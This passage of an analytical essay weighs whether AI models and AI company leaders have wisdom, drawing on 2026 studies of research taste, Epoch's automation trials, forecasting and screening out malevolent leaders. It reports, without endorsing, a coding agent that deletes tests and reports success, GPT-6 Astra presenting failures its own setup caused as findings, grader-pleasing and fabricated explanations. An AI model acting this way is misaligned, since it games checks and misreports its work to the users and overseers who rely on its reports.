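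Bostrom also points out that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality, so it could be true even if Kant was right that reason rules out some goals. A machine with a terrible goal would then be irrational in Kant's sense, but it would plan just as well and be just as dangerous.

### Would an intelligent machine question a foolish goal?

Many people feel that a truly intelligent machine would notice that turning the world into paperclips is pointless. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) discusses a version of this objection, according to which an intelligent agent looks far ahead, considers the people it affects and avoids damage it can't undo, because all of these influence whether it achieves its goal. On this view, wisdom is just a high degree of intelligence.

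Chang grants that smarter systems handle such things better on average, but replies that intelligence helps a system pursue a given goal, while wisdom involves deciding whether to pursue it at all. He also appeals to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but this is circular, because anyone who thinks intelligence brings wisdom already denies that thesis.

A better reply is to ask what would make the goal look foolish to the machine. A man who has saved for a boat for ten years may drop the plan when he realises that he hates the sea, because he also wants to enjoy his retirement. He is judging one desire by another. A machine with a single final goal would have no other desire to judge that goal by, and greater intelligence would only help it make more paperclips. It would consider the people it affects, but only as the selfish director considered the hospitals. A follower of Kant could say that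 reason supplies the missing standard, but would then have to explain why a machine built to predict and plan should act on it.

The objection is stronger when applied to current AI systems, which don't have a single goal. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of competing aims, and then train them further. A model may well question a foolish instruction, but whether it does will depend on its training as well as its intelligence.

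In Chang's example, a user tells a coding agent to clean up a repository, the store of files for a software project. The agent deletes the tests that programmers rely on to find errors, and reports success. The agent may have misunderstood what the user wanted, in which case more intelligence should help. The orthogonality thesis is about the other possibility, that the agent understood the user but was aiming at something else, such as looking tidy to whoever grades its work.

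In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports both kinds in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. He credits the model with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will score highly. But he also quotes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Astra scored 37.6 percent on alignment, roughly how well a system's behaviour fits what people want from it. The previous best score was 9.3 percent. Much of the gain came from health and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. "Very low wisdom" is therefore too sweeping, and Astra's judgement may vary from one situation to another even more than a person's does.

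### Why human correlations may not carry over

Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and rationality in people, but it need not hold for other kinds of mind. People have similar brains and similar childhoods, and a child who is learning algebra is also learning to wait her turn, follow instructions and accept losing an argument. Someone who can prove a new theorem can therefore nearly always work out what a colleague is asking for. Developers can train a model intensively on theorems without giving it anything like a child's other experience.

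A correlation among AI models could also be misleadingly high. Newer models are better than older ones at most things, so almost any two skills will correlate in a sample of models released over several years. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 12 for a similar reason: both increase with age. Comparing models released around the same time would avoid this problem, but there are few of them, and those from the same company aren't independent because they share data and methods.

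AI models can rank differently even on closely related abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These differences are small, but larger ones appear in tasks that need judgement.

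The tests may measure different things in people and machines. A person who gets the Linda problem right has probably resisted a tempting answer, whereas a model may have read the problem and its solution many times during training. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend replacing such problems with new ones that look different but have the same structure.

### Judging research proposals

AI's most impressive results are in fields where an answer is plainly right or wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes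 a test of 50 unpublished research problems in physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of the answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones, a skill that is much harder to mark. The skill matters because AI companies may come to rely on AI for such research. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals that an AI model had written, with four people reading each one. At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed only 53 percent of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again.

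From these scores, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, after the discussion, had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time.

The best of the 19 models in the study, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, which is weak evidence of skill. If 19 people had each tossed a coin for all 92 pairs, there would have been about an even chance that at least one of them did as well. Fable 5 did improve from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason, which suggests that it wasn't only lucky. But a November 2026 rerun by Sarah Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found two newer models near chance and Astra below it.

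Some of the errors resemble human biases. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed the probability they gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Order has no bearing on quality, so this is a kind of framing effect. Each proposal also answered a question about AI safety, and both the models and the researchers were instructed not to focus on how well it did so. But when both proposals answered the same question, how well they answered it seemed to drive 42 percent of the models' judgements. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

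A reader on LessWrong thought *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. People and models might both do better under more realistic conditions, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tried to hand its own work to AI, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones.

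The most revealing failure came in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. A person who makes this mistake may be very intelligent, but has failed to ask whether a surprising result has an ordinary explanation.

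Hong (2026) describes Epoch's second round, published in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* This time, none of six models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability. People with the same IQ can similarly differ in how well they reason. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which looks a lot like myside bias.

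### Knowing what they don't know

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent sure. Researchers have studied calibration in language models more than any other part of wisdom because it is the easiest to score. Johnson and colleagues reviewed this work at the start of 2026 and concluded that models often make up an answer when the right response is "I don't know", and that they have trouble assessing their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

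AI models may bluff partly because of how people mark their answers. If an exam gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always the best policy, so a model trained on such exams will learn to guess rather than admit it doesn't know.

But the models do have some ability to examine their own thinking. They can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them, and on easier problems they can tell whether a step went in the right direction. When asked "could you be wrong?", they bring up possible errors and biases. Stanovich, West and Toplak found something similar in intelligent people, who can set their beliefs aside when told to but often don't notice that they should.

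There is even less evidence on wise reasoning. Johnson and colleagues report that models do well on tests of how to behave in fairly unambiguous situations, but wisdom matters most in ambiguous ones, and they describe tests for those mainly as something for researchers to build.

### Missing wisdom, or tasks that are hard to grade?

In the physics test, GPT-6 Astra sometimes disagreed with the official answers and was right, because the human solutions contained errors. A calculation could show which answer was correct. But TASTE counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the researchers, even if it has noticed something they missed. The ten researchers come from two organisations, so they may also share the same fashions. A score of 60 percent could therefore partly reflect unusual rather than bad judgement.

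Models look much better on questions that an experiment can settle. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed one experiment after another while a separate AI wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert with less than half the computing, though with only eight tasks the true advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores below chance on another test of "research taste", has since taken first place.

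Mowshowitz adds that TasteVal may have serious flaws, and that Astra's score might involve leakage (some prior exposure to the tasks). The two tests also differ in that Sherburn's supplies the problem, whereas judging a proposal includes deciding whether the problem is worth solving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist and found the same division. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

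In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, asked for proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models matched the human researchers in their broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. But this method scores models on how well they predict what researchers will do, so an excellent idea that nobody tried counts as a miss. Hall and Myers's result is more relevant to whether AI can choose a good question, though it relies on a comparison with one scholar.

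AI models may have poor judgement partly because judgement is hard to grade. Developers improve models mostly by scoring their attempts, so skills that nobody can score get less training. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post by frmsaul (2026), describes tasks with a numerical, easily checked result as suitable for AI, but notes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. If models do have worse judgement because it gets less training, their poor scores on it reflect a real gap and aren't just an artefact of grading.

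Epoch's results are the best evidence for a real gap, because its human employees meet the standard that the models fail. Any competent reviewer would also have caught Astra's mistake with the text limit. But some of what Epoch wants is house style, and a cluttered chart doesn't show that a model is unwise. None of these tests requires a model to weigh one person's interests against another's, so they measure judgement in research and are only indirect evidence about practical wisdom. The gap may also close quickly. Epoch's top score rose from 65 to 82 percent in under a month, though the two rounds may not have been equally hard.

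### How to build a wise machine

Johnson and colleagues think developers should aim for wisdom directly. In their account, wisdom exists to deal with intractable problems, which calculation alone can't solve. Some of these problems involve clashing values, outcomes that nobody can foresee, or choices that change what the person wants, such as having a child. Others involve situations that are unlike any before or that keep changing while someone studies them. In still others, a best answer exists, but finding it would take more computing power than anyone has.

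People handle such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as a doctor's risk score. But these strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are each good advice in some situations. A wise person therefore also needs perspectival metacognition to find missing information, choose between strategies and notice when one produces nonsense. For instance, a mother who usually tells her quarrelling children to compromise should think again if one is exploiting the other.

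Johnson and colleagues list six metacognitive strategies. The last column applies them to Chang's coding agent.

| Strategy | What it involves | What a wise coding agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing what one doesn't know | Notice that it can't tell what an old file is for |
| Epistemic deference | Relying on people who know more | Ask the programmer who wrote the file |
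| Scenario flexibility | Considering several ways events could unfold | Consider that another program may need the file next month |
| Context adaptability | Seeing how this case differs from others | Notice that this software runs in a hospital |
| Perspective seeking | Looking for other points of view | Find out what the testers use |
| Viewpoint balancing | Reconciling different interests | Move the file to an archive, so the folder is tidy and nobody loses anything |

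Training a model to do this is difficult because developers usually reward its output, not its reasoning, so it can learn to give wise-sounding answers for bad reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model in two steps, for example first to recognise when it should be humble and then to act humbly. Alternatively, developers could ask for both a strategy and an answer, and reward the model only if both are right. They also suggest adding checkpoints where a model reconsiders or seeks outside confirmation if its confidence is too low.

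They also suggest that no amount of training may be enough, just as no amount of conversation will teach a squirrel to talk, partly because language models produce one word or part of a word at a time without explicitly planning ahead. That reason has become weaker since a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which must have taken a lot of planning. But a mathematician trying to prove a famous conjecture already knows which problem to work on, whereas the coding agent went wrong because it didn't ask.

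Johnson and colleagues would base tests of machine wisdom on tests like Grossmann's interview. Researchers would write new, detailed dilemmas, including some that an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out a request of doubtful ethics. Raters would score the reasoning as well as the decision. When such tests are used on people, raters give credit for each consideration someone mentions. This weakness is likely to be worse in machines, because a language model can mention fifty considerations in a few seconds. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace experience of a system in the real world, and conclude that people should introduce these systems slowly.

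### Why not just give it the right values?

The usual plan for making powerful AI safe is to give it the right goals or values. Johnson and colleagues doubt that this can work by itself, because people disagree about what the right values are. Some want a chatbot to be strictly accurate, while others want it to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. Some cultures put happiness before liberty. Today's values may also be mistaken. A machine built in 1800 to uphold its makers' values might have gone on defending slavery.

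They would rather teach machines to reason wisely among conflicting values. For example, a machine might lean towards inaction whenever an action would be harmful by the standards of *any* of several groups, while continuing to learn what those standards are. But inaction can also do harm, as when a patient goes without a drug. And a machine that balances viewpoints has to start from some idea of whose interests count and how much, so wise reasoning may make it less dogmatic about its values but can't replace them.

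Johnson and colleagues hope that wiser machines will also be kinder, because people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. That correlation may not hold in machines. The researchers suggest that considering others often benefits people in the long run, since people deal with the same partners again and have reputations to protect. A machine that no one could punish or replace would lack that reason to consider others. Johnson and colleagues admit they can only speculate about what an AI's wisdom would be like, but argue that trying to make AI wiser is clearly better than continuing to increase its intelligence alone.

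### Love of truth or good character?

John Vervaeke, who defines rationality as overcoming self-deception, worries more about truth. He argues that people are building machines that are intelligent but not rational, and that greater intelligence alone won't make these machines deceive themselves less. He thinks people should mentor them, as parents bring up a child, until they care about truth. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment fits this worry, because a researcher who cared about the truth would have looked into those empty answers.

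It is unclear whether a machine can care about anything, but developers may not need to know. They could train a system to check surprising results and see whether it makes fewer errors. A more serious problem is that a system could love the truth without being concerned for people, like the manipulative director who wanted accurate beliefs about the hospitals.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, is closer to Aristotle. The company keeps a few absolute prohibitions but generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. But rules can't cover every case, and Anthropic thinks training on a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it is the kind of AI that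 cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

Experiments can test whether lessons spread in this way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits.

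The last result resembles Stanovich's example of the history teacher who drills pupils for the exam. The first result contrasts with Grossmann and Kross's finding that people reason more wisely about a friend's troubles than about their own. The first result also suggests that an AI can learn to behave better by learning to give good advice. That supports Anthropic's preference for explaining reasons over drilling behaviour, but one test with fictional dilemmas can't show that a model would behave as well when it has real power and something to gain.

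### Can anyone check a wise intuition?

Wise machines might be hard to oversee. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, an essay for a competition on automating wisdom, defines wisdom as the ability to form good views *intuitively* about important topics. It compares this ability to one of the networks in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. While a slower search works through how the game might continue, this network, trained on vast numbers of games, picks out promising moves at once but can't explain them.

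The author thinks this would be dangerous in an AI that advises people on important decisions. Until we are confident that such an AI has the right aims, we should be able to check its reasons. The essay therefore recommends an AI like the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues step by step from intuitions that many people share, over one like the Dalai Lama, whose insights may be excellent but are hard to verify.

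Defenders of wise AI can answer that this depends on the definition. A machine that follows Johnson and colleagues' strategies can list whose interests it considered and what information it lacked, and people can check whether it left anyone out. But Johnson and colleagues also report that models often make up explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. The Singer-like AI has the same problem, because it could construct a careful argument for a conclusion it had already reached in some other way.

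Still, people can judge an argument on its merits without knowing where it came from. Nobody needs to know how Claude found its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can check every line. Arguments about what to do can only partly be checked this way. If an AI advises the director to release her company's system, she can check its arithmetic and facts. But the conclusion also depends on how much a lost market matters compared with a risk to patients, and no program can verify that. Even an AI that reasons like Singer must start from intuitions, and someone has to decide how far to trust them.

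People can also judge an adviser by its record. Go players trust a good program's strange moves because it wins. The director could ask her AI for hundreds of smaller judgements, such as which safeguards will fail their next test, and check how often it is right. This works less well for the decisions that matter most, because they are rare and hard to reverse. An adviser with a hidden aim could also give good advice until one of those decisions came along. The essay's caution seems right for such decisions, but it doesn't apply equally to all advice. If the AI advises against the release and can't explain why, the director can wait a week and investigate with little harm done. If it advises in favour and can't explain why, she shouldn't release the system on that basis.

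## How should the people who direct advanced AI be chosen?

An AI adviser can't settle for the director how much a lost market matters compared with a risk to patients, so it is important who the director is. The research on intelligence, rationality and wisdom suggests an argument about how to choose her:

1. Steering advanced AI well takes intelligence, rationality and practical wisdom.
2. AI companies choose the people who do it mainly for their intelligence and drive.
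3. Intelligence brings some rationality with it, but little wisdom.
4. AI companies should therefore change how they choose.

The conclusion also needs the unstated premise that companies can recognise rational and wise people well enough to choose them. This premise is harder to defend than anything on the list.

A company that steers advanced AI plausibly needs intelligence, rationality and wisdom, but they don't all have to come from its director. She has to follow what her engineers tell her, estimate the risk of an attack and weigh the hospitals' interests against her own, but she could rely on her staff for the engineering and on a better forecaster for the estimate. It is harder to delegate knowing when to ask for help and whether to accept an unwelcome answer, so she needs at least some wisdom herself.

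### How today's leaders came to lead

Some of the most powerful people in AI founded the companies they lead, so nobody picked them from a list of candidates. *Artificially incautious* (2026), a news feature about the race to build AI that could replace most office workers, mentions Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Founders reach the top by starting early, raising money and persuading able people to join them. This surely takes intelligence and drive, but motives can matter too. According to the article, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were uneasy about its approach to safety.

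The article also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was poaching AI researchers by offering nine-figure salaries. Such pay shows how much companies value rare technical skill, but it is weaker evidence of how they choose the people who decide when to release a system.

Large companies in other industries don't seem to choose managers by IQ. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), Antonakis, House and Simonton studied middle managers, mostly from seven multinationals. None of the companies reported using intelligence scores for selection. The managers tested had an average IQ of about 111.

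The leaders of AI companies seem to owe their positions to technical or commercial achievement, ambition and being there at the start. These are less direct signs of general intelligence than a test score.

### What a high IQ predicts

Suppose a company could measure intelligence perfectly and hired someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average. If r is the correlation between intelligence and another quality, the person's expected level of that quality is 2 × r standard deviations above average. People with the same IQ vary around this level with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The best estimates of r from research on people are 0.54 for rationality and 0.15 for wisdom.

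| Quality | Correlation with intelligence | Expected level at an IQ of 130 | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 0.54 | +1.08 standard deviations | about 10% |
| Wisdom | 0.15 | +0.30 standard deviations | about 38% |

Someone picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being below average in wisdom. An IQ of 130 lowers that chance only a little, though it greatly lowers the chance of being below average in rationality.

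These figures assume that all three qualities follow bell curves. They also use a correlation for rationality that is corrected for measurement error and one for wisdom that is not. If the tests of wisdom and intelligence each had a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation for wisdom would be 0.19, and the chance of below-average wisdom would fall to about 35 percent. The 10 percent chance of below-average rationality is too low, because a real company has only a noisy test score. With a reliability of 0.85, which Antonakis and colleagues assume for their intelligence test, it rises to about 13 percent. The bigger uncertainty is whether probability problems and talk about dilemmas measure the right things.

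Requiring even higher intelligence would add little wisdom. If the company raised its minimum IQ from 130 to 145, expected wisdom would rise by only 0.15 standard deviations, while the pool of candidates would shrink from about one person in 44 to one in 740.

Even a poor measure of wisdom would help more than selecting for intelligence. Suppose the company has ten finalists with an IQ of 130 and picks the one who scores highest on such a measure. The highest of ten scores is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the measure correlates at 0.4 with real wisdom among these finalists, the person chosen will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations wiser than a typical finalist. With a correlation of only 0.2, the gain would be about 0.3, as much as the company gained by choosing people two standard deviations above average in intelligence. But nobody knows how well any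 existing test correlates with real wisdom, because there is no outside standard to check it against.

### Do intelligent people make better leaders?

Intelligent people lead somewhat better. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. People in such studies vary less in intelligence than the population does, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.27. They concluded that the link was considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

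Leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people *seemed* than to their scores on written tests. A board that relies on its impressions may therefore choose people who look clever, though people may also assume that anyone they consider a good leader is intelligent. The link between intelligence and leadership also depended on how much stress the leader was under. This fits a theory that stress stops leaders from making full use of their intelligence, which would make a high IQ less valuable in a business as hurried as AI.

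Very high intelligence might count against a leader. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that the more intelligent leaders are than their group, the harder they are to understand, which limits their influence. But a leader who isn't clever enough, he argued, will face criticism from cleverer rivals. Balancing these two effects, Simonton calculated that the ideal leader is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average.

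Antonakis and colleagues tested this on 379 managers, of whom 171 took an intelligence test. About eight colleagues rated each manager's leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120, close to the 124 that the theory predicted for these groups, and then fell. The decline was statistically significant by an IQ of about 128. The researchers quote a cynical summary of earlier work: "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

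This is a weak reason to avoid very intelligent directors. If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 scored above the point where the decline became clear. The study also measured what colleagues thought of the managers, not what the managers achieved. In an account from the University of Lausanne, Antonakis says that a very high IQ will be less of a problem in a strategic role, where people judge a leader mainly on results. In Simonton's theory, a leader's ideal IQ also depends on the average IQ of the group. If a company's researchers average 130, their ideal leader would score about 148.

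### What predicts accurate forecasts?

Forecasts are easier to score than leadership, and a good forecaster needs much of what epistemic rationality requires. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports on a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. Over two years, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date.

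The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 75 percent chance scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens. The participants averaged 0.30, while spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have averaged 0.53.

| What the researchers knew about a forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
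|---|---|
| Score on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent thinking before a forecast | 0.30 |
| How often the person updated forecasts | 0.49 |

An employer could measure intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness before hiring anyone. Together they had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, so they explained about 10 percent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Time spent thinking and how often forecasters updated their predictions, which an employer could observe only on the job, explained about 29 percent. All the factors combined explained 41 percent.

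The figure for updating may not mean that frequent updaters had better judgement to begin with. Someone who revises a forecast the day before a question closes knows more than someone who answered months earlier, and when Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared. Still, a director who keeps revising her estimate of a risk as evidence comes in will be right more often than one who doesn't. The evidence for the effects of training and teamwork is stronger, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

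The participants were unusually able, scoring about as well as MIT students on a short test of problems like the bat and ball. A narrow range of ability lowers the correlation with intelligence, but an AI company's finalists would be similarly select, so the low figure may be the relevant one. Practice also seemed to reduce the advantage of more intelligent participants. Scores on an abstract reasoning test correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at only 0.10 on the last 50.

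Forecasters' early accuracy was a good guide to their later accuracy. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart in accuracy for the rest of the two years. A company could therefore ask candidates for promotion to put probabilities on hundreds of questions that will soon have answers, such as whether a safeguard will fail its next test or a project will finish on time, and score their forecasts.

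Companies may soon not need to select people for ordinary forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on standard questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily be due to chance, although four of the professionals beat every individual system. But Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and the director faces one of these. She needs to know how likely an attack is if she releases the system now, and how likely it is if she waits.

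### Do AI experts have better judgement about AI?

Recent experience counts against putting people with excellent general judgement in charge even if they know little about AI, although the tournament might suggest doing so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies mostly expected slightly too much.

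Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, estimated that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete three-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability, which it did in April.

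Knowledge of the field probably helped the experts decide which past trend to extend. The tournament's training taught people to start from comparable cases and historical trends, but this is little help when the trend has just changed. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier pace. Someone who understood the causes of the speed-up had a better chance of predicting which would happen.

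But the result is weaker evidence of expert judgement than it looks, because forecasts about test scores, task lengths and revenue all depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Someone who was right about the pace would do well on most of them, so the scoring is closer to a single test than to the 199 questions in the tournament. The heads of AI companies also have a stake in predicting rapid progress, and anyone who always predicts it will seem to have good judgement whenever it happens.

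Experts have also made large errors in forecasting AI. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI solved it less than two years later. *Artificially incautious* describes a study in which researchers asked biologists and forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test. The median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster 2034, but a model that already existed turned out to perform at that level. Knowing the subject brought the biologists' estimate four years closer than the forecasters', but it was still wrong.

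Steering AI also takes more than predicting what it will be able to do. Correctly predicting how well AI will do on FrontierMath doesn't show that someone can judge how likely an attack on hospitals is, or how much risk the hospitals should bear. A company would do well to look for people who both know the field and have a good record on questions where they had no stake in the answer.

### Keeping malevolent people out

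A knowledgeable and accurate forecaster can still be a manipulative director. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that keeping such people out of powerful positions deserves much more attention. They focus on four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These tend to occur together, so some psychologists infer a general "dark factor" from them, much as they infer g from mental tests. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few people who have these traits to an extreme degree, rather than the many who have them slightly.

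Althaus and Baumann's main evidence is that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had these traits, and each caused enormous harm. They also cite research suggesting that such people may be overrepresented among business and political leaders, perhaps because they want power more than others do. Someone like this would be more likely to ignore warning signs when running an AI project. Althaus and Baumann also want to screen the people whose feedback trains powerful AI systems, since those people may greatly influence how the systems behave.

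The evidence linking leaders' personalities to wider dangers such as war is fairly weak. Historians may find signs of malevolence in a leader because they already know how much harm he did. Ideology and political instability may also matter more than character. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, because it knows of fewer good opportunities.

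Finding the right people is hard in practice. Official diagnoses mostly go to people who commit crimes or suffer serious problems, while the most dangerous people have enough self-control and charm to avoid attention. They can also lie on questionnaires and in interviews.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are highly malevolent. A good test catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, or 49 people, so three-quarters of those it flags are innocent. Among the people who pass, the share of malevolent candidates falls from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent. A company with plenty of good candidates might accept this if it keeps the results secret, since a leak could ruin 49 innocent people. If malevolent candidates can fake the test so well that it catches only four of them, the company still turns away 49 innocent people, but the share falls only to 1.7 percent.

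For this reason Althaus and Baumann want research into measures that people can't manipulate, possibly including brain scans. They compare screening to top-secret security clearances, for which investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. Most people would find that intolerable for a routine job but accept it when the stakes are high. They also warn that a government could brand its opponents as psychopaths, and that judging people by a brain scan means judging them for something they may never have acted on. The same caution applies to outsiders who diagnose a chief executive from interviews and social media posts, because they lack the evidence that a proper investigation would collect and are likely to see malevolence mainly in people they already oppose.

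### Can candidates game the selection?

Candidates who want power will try to look wise as well as kind. Wisdom questionnaires are the easiest to fake, and narcissists rate themselves as wiser than average. Performance tests such as the Berlin test are harder to fake, but candidates can learn to mention context and uncertainty if they know that raters give credit for it. Coaching is less of a problem for a test of probabilistic reasoning, because the skills it teaches are useful in themselves.

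When forecasts are scored, candidates who overstate their confidence do worse in the long run. Suppose a candidate believes that an event has a 75 percent chance but wants to seem decisive. If she reports 75 percent, her expected Brier score is 0.375, where lower is better. If she reports 100 percent, she risks the worst possible score of 2, and her expected score rises to 0.5. Candidates could still improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so Mellers and colleagues compared each forecaster with other people who had answered the same ones.

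Colleagues' reports are another source of evidence that a candidate can only partly control. Antonakis and colleagues had the companies' personnel offices choose the raters, so that managers couldn't nominate their friends. The raters were anonymous, and most were subordinates. Even so, they agreed with each other rather little. One person's rating had a reliability of only about 0.16, and the average of eight had a reliability of about 0.6. By the same formula, 20 raters would give about 0.8 but three would give only 0.36, so a board that phones three people the candidate suggested learns very little.

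Asking more people about a candidate won't help if the candidate has charmed all of them. Althaus and Baumann warn that malevolent people may also bribe or pressure former colleagues. Written records offer some protection because nobody can rewrite them for an interview. For example, a memo from three years ago shows whether a manager reported a failed test to the people it affected.

### Does AI safety need the cleverest people?

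Critics of choosing people for wisdom can reply that the hardest problems in AI safety are technical. A kind and thoughtful person who can't work out whether a model is deceiving its testers won't keep anyone safe. If these problems require exceptional intelligence, adding any other criterion means passing over some of the most intelligent candidates.

This is right about many jobs in AI safety. A company that needs someone to find a flaw in a proof should hire whoever is best at that. But the person who decides how much risk is acceptable doesn't have to be the one who finds the flaw, though she does have to understand the explanation of it. A director who can't follow a technical argument has no way to choose between advisers who disagree, and may believe the more confident one.

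It therefore makes sense to set a high minimum of intelligence and technical knowledge for directors, then use other criteria to choose among those who meet it. This has little downside if several candidates are qualified, as with the ten finalists who all had an IQ of 130. The downside is large if only one person in the world can do the job, which may sometimes be true of a research post but is hard to believe of a chief executive.

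### Who decides who is wise?

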